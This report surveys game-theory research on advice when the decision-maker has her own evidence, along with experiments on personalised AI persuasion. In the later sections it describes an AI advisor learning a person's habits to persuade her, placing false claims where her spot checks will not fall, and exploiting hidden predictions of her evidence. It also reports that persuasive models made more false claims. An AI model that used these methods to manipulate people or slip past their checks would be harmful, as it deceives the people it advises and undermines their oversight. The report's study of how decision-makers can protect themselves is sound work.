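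Whitmeyer's paper is about evidence that both sides see before the advice. In cheap talk, such evidence never lowers the decision-maker's payoff in her best equilibrium if there are only two states or only two actions, but it can if there are at least three of each. So if a minister can only approve or reject, evidence that her advisor also sees can't lower her payoff in her best equilibrium.

### The information effect and the risk effect

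Moreno de Barreda also adds private evidence to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the advisor reveals only an interval. The intervals get longer as the sizes get larger, and at the boundary *a* between two of them the advisor is indifferent between the two messages. If the minister then gets evidence, the advisor's expected payoff from sending a given message changes by

(y − a − b)² − (ŷ − a − b)² − σ²

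Here b is the advisor's bias and y is the size she would build after that message if she had no evidence. With evidence, the size she builds has mean ŷ and variance σ².

The first two terms are the information effect. Her evidence pulls her decision towards the truth, so vague messages hurt the advisor less. She relies more on her evidence after the vaguer, higher message, which makes the pull stronger, so this effect encourages exaggeration. The last term is the risk effect. The advisor no longer knows exactly what she will build and dislikes the uncertainty. That uncertainty is also greater after the vaguer message, so the risk effect encourages honesty.

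With squared-error losses, the information effect is the larger of the two at each boundary. Moreno de Barreda proves that, however small the bias, no communication is possible once the evidence is precise enough. Suppose the right size is 0. If the advisor says so, the minister builds a dam of size 0. If it says nothing, she relies on her evidence, and her estimate can only err upwards. The advisor prefers that small excess, so it won't report the smallest sizes, and communication about larger sizes then fails too.

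At a bias of 0.05, the advisor sends a minister who has no evidence one of three messages, with boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467, and her payoff is −0.0159. If she has a survey with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.3, about the same as her initial uncertainty, the boundaries fall to 0.086 and 0.39. The messages alone would then give her −0.0213. With the survey as well she gets −0.0162, slightly less than when she had no survey. The survey makes her better off only if its standard deviation is below about 0.17. Below 0.09 the advisor tells her nothing, but the survey is then precise enough that she hardly needs advice.

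The loss here is small, and how often it occurs depends on the kind of error. If the survey's errors are spread evenly up to some maximum, the minister loses only when that maximum is between about 0.30 and 0.34. An extremely risk-averse advisor can become more informative. In one example, an advisor whose loss grows with the sixth power of the distance reveals something only to a minister who has evidence.

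The decision-maker might promise not to commission a survey, but once she has heard the advice she would always gain from a free one. If surveys cost money, she may buy one only after a vague message. Moreno de Barreda shows that this can make the advice worse than if surveys were free, because exaggerating then leads her to buy a survey, which protects the advisor from an oversized dam.

### Why the advisor can't believe her report

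The minister might try to get better advice by first telling the advisor what she knows. Chen (2009), in *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information*, shows why this usually fails when her report is also cheap talk. In Chen's model, the minister has either a low or a high signal, and a high one makes larger sizes more likely. The advisor again wants a bigger dam than she does. The argument goes as follows:

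1. Suppose the advisor believes her report. She then has no private evidence left, and the two play the ordinary cheap-talk game, starting from the updated belief.
2. If she reports a high signal, the advisor expects her to build bigger after any message. Exaggerating is then more likely to produce a dam that is too big even for the advisor.
3. The advisor therefore says "small" over a wider range of sizes.
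4. This makes its messages more useful to her whichever signal she has. The advisor's bias had made the "small" range too narrow and the "large" range too wide, and the change evens them out.
5. A minister with a low signal would therefore also report a high one, so the advisor has no reason to believe the report.

Step 4 can fail if the "small" range widens too much, and Chen gives a condition that rules this out. In the main example, the bias is 0.15, and the chance of a high signal rises steadily from 25 percent when the right size is 0 to 75 percent when it is 1.

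| | Advisor believes the signal is low | Advisor believes the signal is high |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary between "small" and "large" | 0.132 | 0.25 |
| Payoff of a minister with a low signal | −0.048 | −0.031 |
| Payoff of a minister with a high signal | −0.055 | −0.039 |

Here the decision-maker gains by seeming to favour what the advisor wants. Her incentive was the reverse in the bank and platform examples, where a committed advisor gave better information to people who claimed to be pessimistic. Chen notes that the same problem arises with private preferences, since every decision-maker would like the advisor to think that their interests are close.

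The signal itself is worth almost nothing to her in this example. Without advice, it raises her average payoff from −0.083 to −0.076. With advice, she gets −0.0433 if she has no signal, −0.0432 if the advisor can see it, and −0.0434 if she keeps it private and the advisor still says only "small" or "large".

An advisor that can't see her signal may also divide the sizes differently. In one equilibrium of the same example, it says "extreme" if the right size is below 0.109 or above 0.905, and "moderate" otherwise. After "extreme", she builds 0.28 if her signal is low and 0.68 if it is high. The advisor accepts this because her signal will probably point to the correct extreme. Chen compares the advisor to an estate agent who says "it is up to you" about very low or very high offers and argues for accepting the ones in between.

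### What she can reveal

A decision-maker's report can be credible only if it gets her no better advice than her other possible reports, since otherwise she would always choose it. Chen's minister can't meet this requirement with just two signals, but with more, she may be able to group them so that she has no reason to misreport.

Chiba and Hori (2020), in *Two-sided Strategic Information Transmission*, study a case where her evidence is independent of the advisor's. Suppose the advisor knows a river's flow, the minister knows the demand for water, and the right size of the dam is the flow multiplied by the demand. Each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the advisor's bias is 1/12. The advisor behaves as if its bias about the flow were

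b × E[d] / E[d²]

where d is the demand. This comes to ⅛, and the advisor tells her only whether the flow is above or below ¼.

The decision-maker can truthfully reveal whether the demand, d, is between 3/7 and 6/7. E[d]/E[d²] is 3/2 either way, so the advisor still divides the flow at ¼. If the ratio is the same after every report, it must also equal the ratio with no report. Chiba and Hori therefore find that in her best equilibrium, her reports never improve the advice. Their proof assumes squared-error losses and a right action that combines the two sides' information by multiplication or addition. If the right size were the sum of the demand and the flow, her report would not affect the advisor.

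Knowing the demand helps her, even though revealing it doesn't. If she didn't know it, the advisor would behave as if its bias were 1/6 and divide the flow at 1/6 instead of the more useful 1/4. Her evidence is about demand, so she can't use it to correct a lie about the flow, and only the risk effect remains, without the information effect.

Chen gives an example in which a partial report does improve the advice. The minister's signal can be low, middling or high, and a middling signal is uninformative. She reports only whether it is middling. If she says it is, the advisor tells her whether the right size is below 0.0002. Otherwise, the advisor tells her whether the size is extreme or moderate, which is useful only if her signal is low or high. She therefore has no reason to lie. But the message about sizes below 0.0002 raises her payoff by only about 0.00005. The example also depends on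 a bias of 0.2499, since at 0.249 she would always claim a middling signal.

These results are about reports she could make up. Handing over the engineering report itself is different if the advisor can tell it is genuine. Chiba and Hori cite a later paper by Chen and Gordon in which a decision-maker who can prove her signal can reveal it fully. Chen points out that she may still prefer to stay silent, because in some cases an advisor that knew she had a high signal would tell her nothing, while one that was unsure of her signal would at least say whether the right size was extreme or moderate.

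### Evidence that makes the advisor more truthful

Moreno de Barreda describes three early papers in which the decision-maker's evidence improves the advice. In Seidmann's paper, the evidence lets her distinguish between advisors that rank the outcomes the same way but differ in their attitude to risk. In Watson's, each side has information the other lacks, and the advisor doesn't know which action it wants until the two sets of information are combined, so it prefers to tell the truth. In Olszewski's, the advisor wants to seem honest, and the decision-maker can check its statements against what she knows.

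Evidence about the same fact the advisor knows can also help, even if the advisor doesn't care about its reputation. *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2012) studies a signal that is either exactly right or worthless, when the decision-maker can't tell which. For example, the minister's report may be about the wrong site. She trusts the report more if the advice agrees with it, but if they conflict, she concludes that the report is worthless and follows the advice. A lie is more likely than the truth to conflict with the report, and it then has its full effect on her decision, which again risks an oversized dam.

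At a bias of 0.15, the boundary between "small" and "large" is 0.2 if the minister has no evidence. In Chen's example, a private signal lowers it to 0.183, which makes the messages less useful. If the signal is instead exactly right 30 percent of the time and uninformative otherwise, Ishida and Shimizu's conditions allow a boundary as high as 0.226. The effect of evidence on advice therefore depends on how the evidence can be wrong, as well as how often. When the bias is large, however, making an already reliable signal more reliable can worsen the advice. In a different model from 2016, Ishida and Shimizu found that an advisor reveals nothing to a decision-maker who is equally well informed.

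Advice also changes if lying has a direct downside for the advisor. Suppose the advisor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a dam is sound, and a false message would make the minister think it is 50 percent. If she will hear nothing else, the lie raises her belief by 20 points. If she will also hear from an independent engineer who is right 80 percent of the time, the advisor expects her belief to average 43 percent, so the lie raises it by only 13 points on average. If the engineer is right 90 percent of the time, the average increase is 7 points.

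Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove that better evidence always has this effect on average when there are two states. In their models the advisor wants her belief to be as high as possible. If lying or concealing facts directly lowers the advisor's payoff, better outside evidence makes it reveal more. If disclosing facts directly lowers its payoff, the advisor reveals less because it expects her to find out anyway, and she can end up worse off. Outside evidence moves her belief towards the truth, as in Moreno de Barreda's model, but here her belief can never be too high for the advisor, so the evidence only makes lying less rewarding.

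### When a trace of evidence is enough

If the advisor can commit, the decision-maker's private evidence reduces the advisor's payoff very little when that evidence is very weak. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) shows that in cheap talk with two states and an advisor whose preferences don't depend on the state, such weak evidence can eliminate the advisor's best equilibrium.

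In a version of their example, the rock at the dam site is equally likely to be hard or soft. The minister chooses the hard-rock design if she is at least 60 percent sure the rock is hard, the soft-rock design if she is at least 60 percent sure it is soft, and otherwise builds nothing. The advisor gets a payoff of 4 from the soft-rock design, 3 from the hard-rock design and 1 if she builds nothing.

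If she has no evidence, the advisor always says "soft" when the rock is soft, and admits that it is hard a third of the time when it is hard. After hearing "soft", she is 60 percent sure the rock is soft, which leaves her indifferent, and she builds the soft-rock design two thirds of the time. Both messages are then worth 3 to the advisor. This kind of equilibrium still exists if she gets a weak signal, because the advisor needs to be indifferent between messages only when the rock is hard. If her signal is right 60 percent of the time, the advisor admits the rock is hard 56 percent of the time when it is, the advisor's average payoff rises to about 3.17, and she gains too.

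She may also have a cheaper design for hard rock, which she prefers if she is at least 80 percent sure that the rock is hard, and which is worth nothing to the advisor. The advisor would then get nothing by admitting outright that the rock is hard. It has to send each message some of the time in both states, so it must be indifferent between the messages in each state. If she has no evidence of her own, it can still do this and get 3. But if she has any signal, her reaction to a message depends partly on the signal, and therefore on the state, so the old equilibrium no longer holds. If the signal is equally reliable in both states, the advisor gets only 2, however weak the signal is. With some other weak signals, it gets barely more than 1, its payoff from saying nothing.

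Arieli and colleagues prove that the advisor can keep its best payoff under every weak signal only if it can get that payoff by saying nothing or by using a message that reveals one of the states for certain. An advisor whose messages are all vague is therefore the most vulnerable to evidence it can't see.

### Limiting what she can see of the advice

A decision-maker can also learn more from an advisor by giving up some access to its messages. In *Bayesian Elicitation*, Whitmeyer (2020) gives the example of an executive deciding whether to close a branch that has a two-thirds chance of being viable. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and chooses whether to invest in equipment. He gains 1 from investing only if the branch is viable, and he gains 2 if it stays open. If the executive watches his decision, he makes the same choice whether or not the branch is viable, so she learns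 nothing, keeps it open, and is right two thirds of the time.

Suppose the executive sees only a report from a neutral middle manager. If the branch manager invests, the middle manager reports "fine". If not, the middle manager reports "bad" or "fine" with equal probability. A branch manager with a failing branch can now make the right investment decision and face only a 50 percent risk of closure, which he is just willing to accept. The executive closes the branch whenever the report is "bad", and is right five sixths of the time.

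Whitmeyer proves that when a decision-maker has two actions and cares about the advisor's message only for its information, she does as well with the best filter on that message as with a binding promise about how she will respond to each message. With that filter, evidence that both sides see beforehand can't hurt her. Both results can fail with three or more actions.

The remedy depends on the advisor having its own reason to tell the truth. If the manager gained 10 from keeping the branch open, he would accept only a 10 percent risk of closure, and the executive would be right just 70 percent of the time. No filter would make a cheap-talk advisor that cares only about getting a dam approved informative.

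When the two sides' interests are closer, a filter can help even in pure cheap talk. Whitmeyer recounts an example by Myerson in which two people communicate better by carrier pigeon if the pigeon sometimes gets lost. Experimental evidence is mixed. In one experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim, an intermediary that obscured some answers made people more truthful, but the loss of information could outweigh the gain. In a later experiment by the same group, an intermediary left the receivers better off.

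The minister would also have to be unable to open the advisor's original message, since she would always want to read it. A filter can make an AI advisor more candid only if the model responds to it, for example because its training included the filter. Filtering the messages of a finished model that doesn't respond to the filter would just remove information.

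## Learning a decision-maker's habits from past choices

In the hidden case, the advisor knows how reliable the decision-maker's sources are but not what they have just told her. An advisor that deals with her repeatedly can learn from her choices how reliable those sources are, how strongly she reacts to advice, and which claims she tends to check. This knowledge can make her easier to persuade, even though it doesn't reveal her current evidence.

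### Finding a hidden source

In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, Vurankaya and Topcu present an algorithm for an advisor who never observes the decision-maker's private signal. In each round, the advisor announces a rule for choosing messages, observes the state, sends a message and then sees only the decision-maker's action. In the paper's example, an online platform's customers all read the same review site before buying, and the platform sees what they buy but not what they read.

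In the bank example with a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, the test result alone has to put the probability of solvency at 0.323 for depositors with good news to stay, and at 0.722 for those with bad news. A regulator that doesn't know these numbers can find them as follows:

1. It picks a belief to try, such as 0.4, and designs a message that produces this belief as often as possible. Here it sends the message for every insolvent bank and two in three solvent ones.
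2. It repeats this over many rounds and counts how often depositors stay after the message, separately for solvent and insolvent banks.
3. It tries other beliefs, repeatedly halving the gaps between them, to find the points where these frequencies jump.
4. It reads the reliability of the hidden source from the size of each jump.
5. It works out the best rule for a source of that kind, adds a small safety margin, and uses that rule from then on.

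| Belief that the test result alone would produce | Depositors who stay, bank solvent | Depositors who stay, bank insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.323 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.323 to 0.722 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.722 or more | 100% | 100% |

The frequency jumps at 0.323, by 70 percentage points for solvent banks and 30 for insolvent ones. The regulator can conclude that depositors get good news about 70 percent of solvent banks and 30 percent of insolvent ones. The second jump, of 30 points for solvent banks and 70 for insolvent ones, shows how often depositors get bad news.

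Since the regulator knows the depositor's payoffs, it could calculate each jump's location from its size. Vurankaya and Topcu measure the location separately because the regulator needs to know it more precisely than the size. A small error in the size barely affects the regulator's forecast of how many depositors will stay, but a message that falls just short of a jump convinces none of the depositors it was meant for.

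When there are more than two states, a hidden source can divide the possible beliefs into an enormous number of regions, each with its own pattern of behaviour. The algorithm searches along only one randomly chosen line, from beliefs at which the decision-maker would refuse to beliefs at which she would accept. Each possible signal causes at most one jump in her behaviour along this line, so there are no more jumps than signals. The algorithm may miss signals that are very rare or almost conclusive, but the advisor does only slightly worse on average without them.

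An advisor can also use a record of this kind to distinguish a minister's private evidence from her standard of proof, which a single refusal doesn't allow. A minister who has no source but demands a lot of proof goes from never approving to always approving at one level of proof, which is the same for sound and unsound dams. If she has an informative source, her approval rate rises in several jumps, and their sizes differ between sound and unsound dams. The advisor needs to know which dams were sound to see that difference.

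### What the guarantee covers

The paper measures the advisor's regret, which is its total shortfall over T rounds compared with an advisor that knew the source's reliability from the start. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on regret grows as T^(3/4). The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

This is slow. With the bank example's numbers, and ignoring logarithms and unstated constants, the bound on the average shortfall falls to 10 percentage points only after about 25 million rounds. The bound covers the worst case, though, and in the bank example itself, trying about 15 beliefs a few dozen times each would locate both jumps to within about a percentage point. Even that is far more decisions than one minister will make about dams. An advisor could pool the choices of many people, but only if those people's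 sources are equally reliable.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The decision-maker has two options and uses the same source throughout.
- Given the state, what the source tells her is independent of the advisor's message.
- The advisor knows the initial odds, her payoffs and how many different signals the source can send.
- The advisor learns the true state in every round.
- She knows the advisor's rule, applies Bayes' rule and makes the choice that is best for her in that round.

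The decision-maker can benefit by breaking some of these assumptions. Suppose the regulator has learned that depositors' signals are right 70 percent of the time and has settled on its pass-fail test. If their signals then improve to 80 percent without its knowledge, a pass no longer convinces depositors with bad news. The probability of a run rises from 0.307 to 0.56, and a depositor's average payoff is 0.32, compared with 0.26 if the regulator knew about the improvement and switched to the soft test. The algorithm stops exploring once it has settled on a rule, so it wouldn't detect the change.

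A decision-maker can also mislead the advisor about her habits. Suppose a depositor who faces the same regulator for years stays only when the test result alone puts solvency at 90 percent or more. She then looks like someone with no private source and a very high standard, so the regulator's best response is to pass only one in nine insolvent banks. This gives her a payoff of 0.39, compared with 0.257 if she responds naturally. But while the regulator is learning, she has to run from some banks she would rather have stayed with.

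### Knowing the source and knowing today's news

This method can at best lower the probability of a run to 0.307, however long the regulator studies depositors. That is the same probability as when the depositor's signal is hidden from the regulator. If the regulator could see the signal, it could lower the probability to 0.215. Past choices can't close this gap because each depositor's signal is drawn afresh. To do better, the regulator has to predict the current depositor's signal.

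In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) study an advisor that can query a simulator of the decision-maker before choosing its rule. Each query describes a rule and a message, and the simulator returns what she would do given the evidence she holds. In a yes-or-no decision, under their assumptions, her possible private signals can be ranked from the one that makes her most sceptical to the one that makes her most optimistic. Each answer shows whether her signal falls above or below some point on that scale, so ten well-chosen queries can distinguish about a thousand possible signals. In the bank example, the advisor needs only one query, which asks whether she would stay if the test result put solvency at 50 percent. If she would, her private evidence is good news.

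Harris and colleagues suggest that the simulator could be a machine learning model that predicts a depositor's behaviour. But a model built only from past choices couldn't answer the query about today. It could predict only that depositors stay 70 percent of the time if the bank is solvent and 30 percent if it isn't. It would need an input that depends on today's news, such as a question the depositor has just asked.

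Harris and colleagues show that the simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because the advisor's payoff falls gradually as the simulator becomes less accurate. The table illustrates this with the bank example, assuming the advisor guesses the depositor's news correctly 80 percent of the time, whatever the news and whether or not the bank is solvent.

| What the regulator knows about the depositor's news | Run probability | Depositor's payoff |
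|---|---|---|
| Only how reliable it is | 0.307 | 0.257 |
| An 80 percent guess, and she sees which test it chose for her | 0.254 | 0.183 |
| An 80 percent guess, and she sees only the result | 0.220 | 0.165 |
| The news itself | 0.215 | 0.165 |

In the second row, the depositor keeps a fifth of her information rent because the regulator gives its frank pass-fail test only to depositors it believes have bad news, and it wrongly includes one in five of those with good news. In the third row, she keeps none of it, because the regulator can make the same message depend on its guess without her knowing what it guessed. Harris and colleagues assume that she can see the rule chosen for her, as in the second row. Someone talking to a chatbot is closer to the third, since she sees the answer but not the prediction behind it. Even an imperfect prediction can then help the advisor nearly as much as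 seeing the evidence.

### Inferring the odds from other people's choices

A new advisor may not know how common good projects are, although the people it advises do. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) shows what such an advisor can infer if it knows only how often earlier decision-makers said yes.

In his example, a new prosecutor knows that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants and that judges convict if guilt is at least 50 percent likely. If earlier prosecutors all sought as many convictions as possible, half of the convicted defendants were guilty and none of the acquitted ones were, so 20 percent of defendants are guilty. If they all sought as many acquittals as possible, every convicted defendant and half of the acquitted ones were guilty, so 70 percent of defendants are guilty. The true figure could be anywhere between 20 and 70 percent.

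The prosecutor assumes the worst case, in which 20 percent of defendants are guilty. He recommends convicting every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones, which guarantees him the old conviction rate of 40 percent. If 30 percent of defendants are guilty, his conviction rate is 47.5 percent, compared with 60 percent if he had known that share.

This works with two states, but it fails for yes-or-no decisions with three or more. Suppose the minister gains 1 from approving a sound dam, loses 1 from a leaky one and loses 2 from one liable to collapse. Ministers have approved half of all dams. That approval rate would fit a world where a quarter of dams are sound, a quarter leaky and half liable to collapse, but it would also fit one where a quarter are sound and the rest leaky. In the first world, the advisor does best by recommending every sound and leaky dam. In the second, the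 minister would ignore those recommendations and approve nothing, because three quarters of the recommended dams would leak.

Rosenthal proves that in such cases no rule is guaranteed to match the past approval rate, unless that rate was 0 or 100 percent. The advisor can restore the guarantee by finding out how common each kind of bad dam is. An AI advisor might get these frequencies from public statistics, without learning anything more about the minister.

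### Learning how strongly she reacts to advice

The decision-makers so far apply Bayes' rule correctly. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* drops this assumption and studies someone who gives advice too little weight. If her initial belief is μ₀ and Bayes' rule would move it to ν, she acts as if it were

(1 − α)μ₀ + αν

Here α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 she follows Bayes' rule, and at α = 0 she ignores the advice.

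Suppose the minister has no report and α is 0.5. To raise her belief from 30 percent to the 50 percent she needs, the advisor must send a message that would justify a belief of 70 percent. It can then recommend only 18 percent of unsound dams, instead of 43 percent. Her approval rate falls from 60 to 43 percent, and her average payoff rises from 0 to 0.17. She benefits from her reluctance because the advisor has to give her stronger evidence. If α were below about 0.29, no message could persuade her.

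The ordinary message would raise her belief to only 40 percent, and she would reject every dam. The advisor therefore has good reason to learn α, which it can do by watching whether she follows its recommendations.

The paper's algorithm starts with a very strong message and weakens it in small steps until she refuses. α then lies between the last two values tried, and the algorithm repeats the process within that range with a much smaller step, equal to the square of the previous one. This works better than the more obvious method of testing the midpoint of the possible values and repeatedly halving the range, because a message that is too strong loses the advisor only a few approvals it could have won, while she rejects a message that is even slightly too weak. Over 65,536 rounds, she refuses at most five of the algorithm's recommendations.

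The advisor's total regret grows only in proportion to log log T. Learning is much faster here than in the hidden-source problem because the same message always produces the same choice. With a hidden source, the decision-maker's choice also depends on news that the advisor can't see.

This knowledge can also carry over between decisions. The paper shows that the regret grows just as slowly if the odds and payoffs change from round to round, as long as α stays the same and some regularity conditions hold. An advisor could therefore learn how the minister weighs its advice from many minor decisions and use that knowledge in an important one. Its knowledge of her source carries over less well, since knowing how reliable her dam reports are would help little in judging her sources on banks.

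The paper also proves that advice never leaves this kind of decision-maker worse off on average than no advice. Because she gives messages too little weight, she may keep the choice she would have made without advice when switching would be better. But if a message does make her switch, the new choice looks at least as good to her despite this underweighting, and giving the message its full weight would support the switch at least as strongly.

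The proof covers only people who under-react. If α is instead 1.5, the minister's belief moves one and a half times as far as it should. A message that justifies a belief of 43 percent then raises hers to 50 percent, and she approves the dam. She approves 69 percent of dams and loses 0.09 on average, whereas she would lose nothing by rejecting them all.

The paper uses an example with three actions to show how hiding a bias can help or hurt the decision-maker. She starts with a belief of 10 percent. She prefers the middle action once her belief reaches 20 percent and the top action once it reaches 50 percent. The advisor likes the top action best. If it assumes that she follows Bayes' rule, its favourable message justifies a belief of 50 percent.

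- If α is 0.2, this message raises her belief only to 18 percent, so she never moves and gains nothing. An advisor that knows α sends a message that justifies 60 percent. She takes the middle action and gets 0.33 on average.
- If α is one third, the 50 percent message raises her belief to 23 percent. She takes the middle action and gets 0.30. An advisor that knows α weakens the message to 40 percent, which is just enough, and she gets 0.25.

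### Checks that the advisor can predict

An advisor can also learn which of its claims the decision-maker usually checks. Suppose an AI advisor gives the minister a report with 40 factual claims, 4 of them false, and she has time to check 5. If she picks the 5 at random, she finds at least one false claim with probability 0.43. If the advisor can predict all 5, it puts the false claims elsewhere and she never finds one. If it can predict only 3 and she picks 2 more at random from the remaining 37, she finds at least one false claim with probability 0.21.

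Random checks are weaker when the advisor needs only one false claim, since checking 5 of 40 claims finds it one time in eight. They still deter an advisor that loses more than eight times as much from being caught as it gains from the lie. The chance of detection also grows if the advisor keeps lying. Over ten reports with one false claim each, the decision-maker catches at least one with probability 0.74.

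If the minister checks only the most important claims, the advisor can predict that too. She can instead check important claims with higher probability while leaving every claim some chance of being checked. Suppose there are ten important claims and thirty minor ones, and a lie about an important claim is worth three times as much to the advisor as a lie about a minor one. She could check each important claim with probability 1/4 and each minor one with probability 1/12, which still averages 5 checks. A penalty more than 12 times the value of a minor lie then deters both kinds of lie. If she checked every claim with probability 1/8, deterring lies about important claims would take a penalty more than 24 times that value.

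The decision-maker should use dice or a random number generator to pick claims. If she picks claims that feel random to her, a good model of her habits may predict some of them.

The choice has to be unpredictable when the advisor writes the report, but it may not have to stay secret afterwards. Computer scientists have studied this difference in interactive proofs, where a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a statement is true. The verifier doesn't trust the prover but can flip coins and ask questions.

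A standard example concerns two graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. They are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels, then shows the prover the result and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

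This test depends on a private coin, because a prover that saw the coin could always answer correctly. Even a prover that could only predict the coin 90 percent of the time would pass 20 rounds with a false claim about 12 percent of the time.

Yet Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) showed in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* that any interactive proof with private coins can be replaced by one in which the prover sees each coin as soon as the verifier flips it. The new proof replaces the question that relied on secret coins with a claim about the size of a set (Sudan and Glasser, 2007, *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*).

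In a simplified version for two graphs, suppose each graph has six points and no symmetries, so it has 720 differently labelled versions. Together, the graphs have 1,440 versions if they are not isomorphic, but only 720 if they are. The verifier publicly picks a random rule that sorts labelled graphs into 2,880 bins, and then picks a bin at random. It asks the prover for a version of either graph that falls into that bin, along with the relabelling that produces it. The prover can do this at least 37.5 percent of the time if there are 1,440 versions, and at most 25 percent if there are 720. Over many repetitions, the verifier can tell whether the graphs are isomorphic. Seeing the verifier's random choices doesn't help the prover, because it can't add versions to the set.

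Keeping the verifier's random coins secret can still reduce the prover's work. According to *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion to public coins can greatly increase an honest prover's computation.

The minister's spot check doesn't need this kind of conversion. Once the report is final, she can draw the 5 claims in public and still have a 0.43 chance of finding a false one, because the advisor can no longer change the report. If she lets the advisor revise it after the draw, the advisor can correct the false claims she is about to check and leave the other false ones.

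## Experiments that give AI persuaders facts about their audience

The formal models assume an advisor that makes the best possible use of what it knows. To find out how well language models do this, researchers give a model some facts about a person and measure whether it persuades her better. In the cleanest design, they decide at random whether the model gets the facts and keep everything else the same. Most of these experiments supply facts such as age, political party or personality, which are clues to a person's private preferences but reveal little about the evidence she holds.

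### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result. In the experiment, 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Half of the GPT-4 opponents and half of the human opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The prompt told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

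When GPT-4 had the six facts about a participant, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with it were 81.2 percent higher than in a debate between two people without personal data (95 percent interval 26.0 to 160.7). Relative to the same baseline, the odds were 21.9 percent higher with GPT-4 without the facts (−16.2 to 77.3) and 15.7 percent lower with a human opponent who had them (−42.2 to 23.0), but both of these intervals include zero.

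The headline figure therefore compares a tailored AI with an untailored human. Isolating the effect of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article reported a significant difference here too (P = 0.04), but that result came from a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published a corrected analysis in September, in *Author Correction*, in which the facts raise the odds by 48.7 percent (interval −2.9 to 127.6, P = 0.07). They accept that this comparison alone can't establish that personal data helped. Each condition had only 150 debates, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

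It is also unclear how the facts would have helped. GPT-4's style was almost the same with and without them, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts changed which issues it raised.

### A much larger test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. In each conversation, a model tried to persuade the participant of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

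The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest added the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it to the model's prompt. The second trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other items, such as age, party and confidence in the opinion. The third gave the same data to a reward model, a second AI system that picks the most persuasive of several candidate replies. The comparison group had the same kind of conversation with an AI that didn't have the data.

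Averaged over all three methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points of persuasion, and no method added more than 1 point. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, and other changes to the persuader increased persuasion much more than personal data did.

| Change to the persuader | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
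| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| A prompt to argue from facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| A reward model, added to open-source models | 2.32 (P < 0.001) |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, instead of August 2024 | 3.50 (P < 0.001) |

The most persuasive models made many checkable claims, and more of those claims were false. When the prompt asked the newer GPT-4o for facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. A decision-maker with her own evidence has some protection against this kind of persuasion, because she may recognise a false claim.

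Each participant wrote at least two messages, so even the models without personal data could respond to whatever those messages revealed. The 0.43 points therefore measure what the personal data added to what the models could already get from the conversation.

### The 2024 experiments and how to measure tailoring

An earlier experiment used single messages instead of conversations. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, showed 8,587 Americans either no message or one message of about 200 words written by GPT-4. Some messages used up to nine of the reader's attributes, from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. Other messages used false attributes, and others used none. The table shows how much each kind of message raised support for a policy position, compared with no message.

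| Issue | No personal data | True attributes | False attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 points | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages were slightly less effective than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.23). Tailoring to more attributes didn't reliably help either. Messages based on false attributes were half as effective as generic ones (P = 0.016), so an advisor with false information about its audience may do better to send a generic message.

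Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may be inaccurate about what particular groups think. Or it may be accurate about a group's typical view but treat all the group's members alike, which produces stereotyped messages.

Other work from the same year found benefits from tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, in which GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote advertisements and appeals for people with particular personality traits or moral values. The prompts were as simple as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Extraverts and people open to new experiences preferred the ads tailored to them, but tailoring ads to agreeableness had no such effect. Telling participants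 that an AI had written the ads for different personalities didn't significantly change the results.

Most of these results concern how persuasive people found a message. In a preregistered sub-study, 320 people each saw one version of a phone ad and one version of a climate speech. A better match between message and reader raised the rated effectiveness of both, with standardised effects of 0.25 (0.03 to 0.47) for the ad and 0.23 (0.02 to 0.43) for the speech. The effects on what people said they would pay or donate were 0.04 (−0.19 to 0.27) and 0.08 (−0.14 to 0.30).

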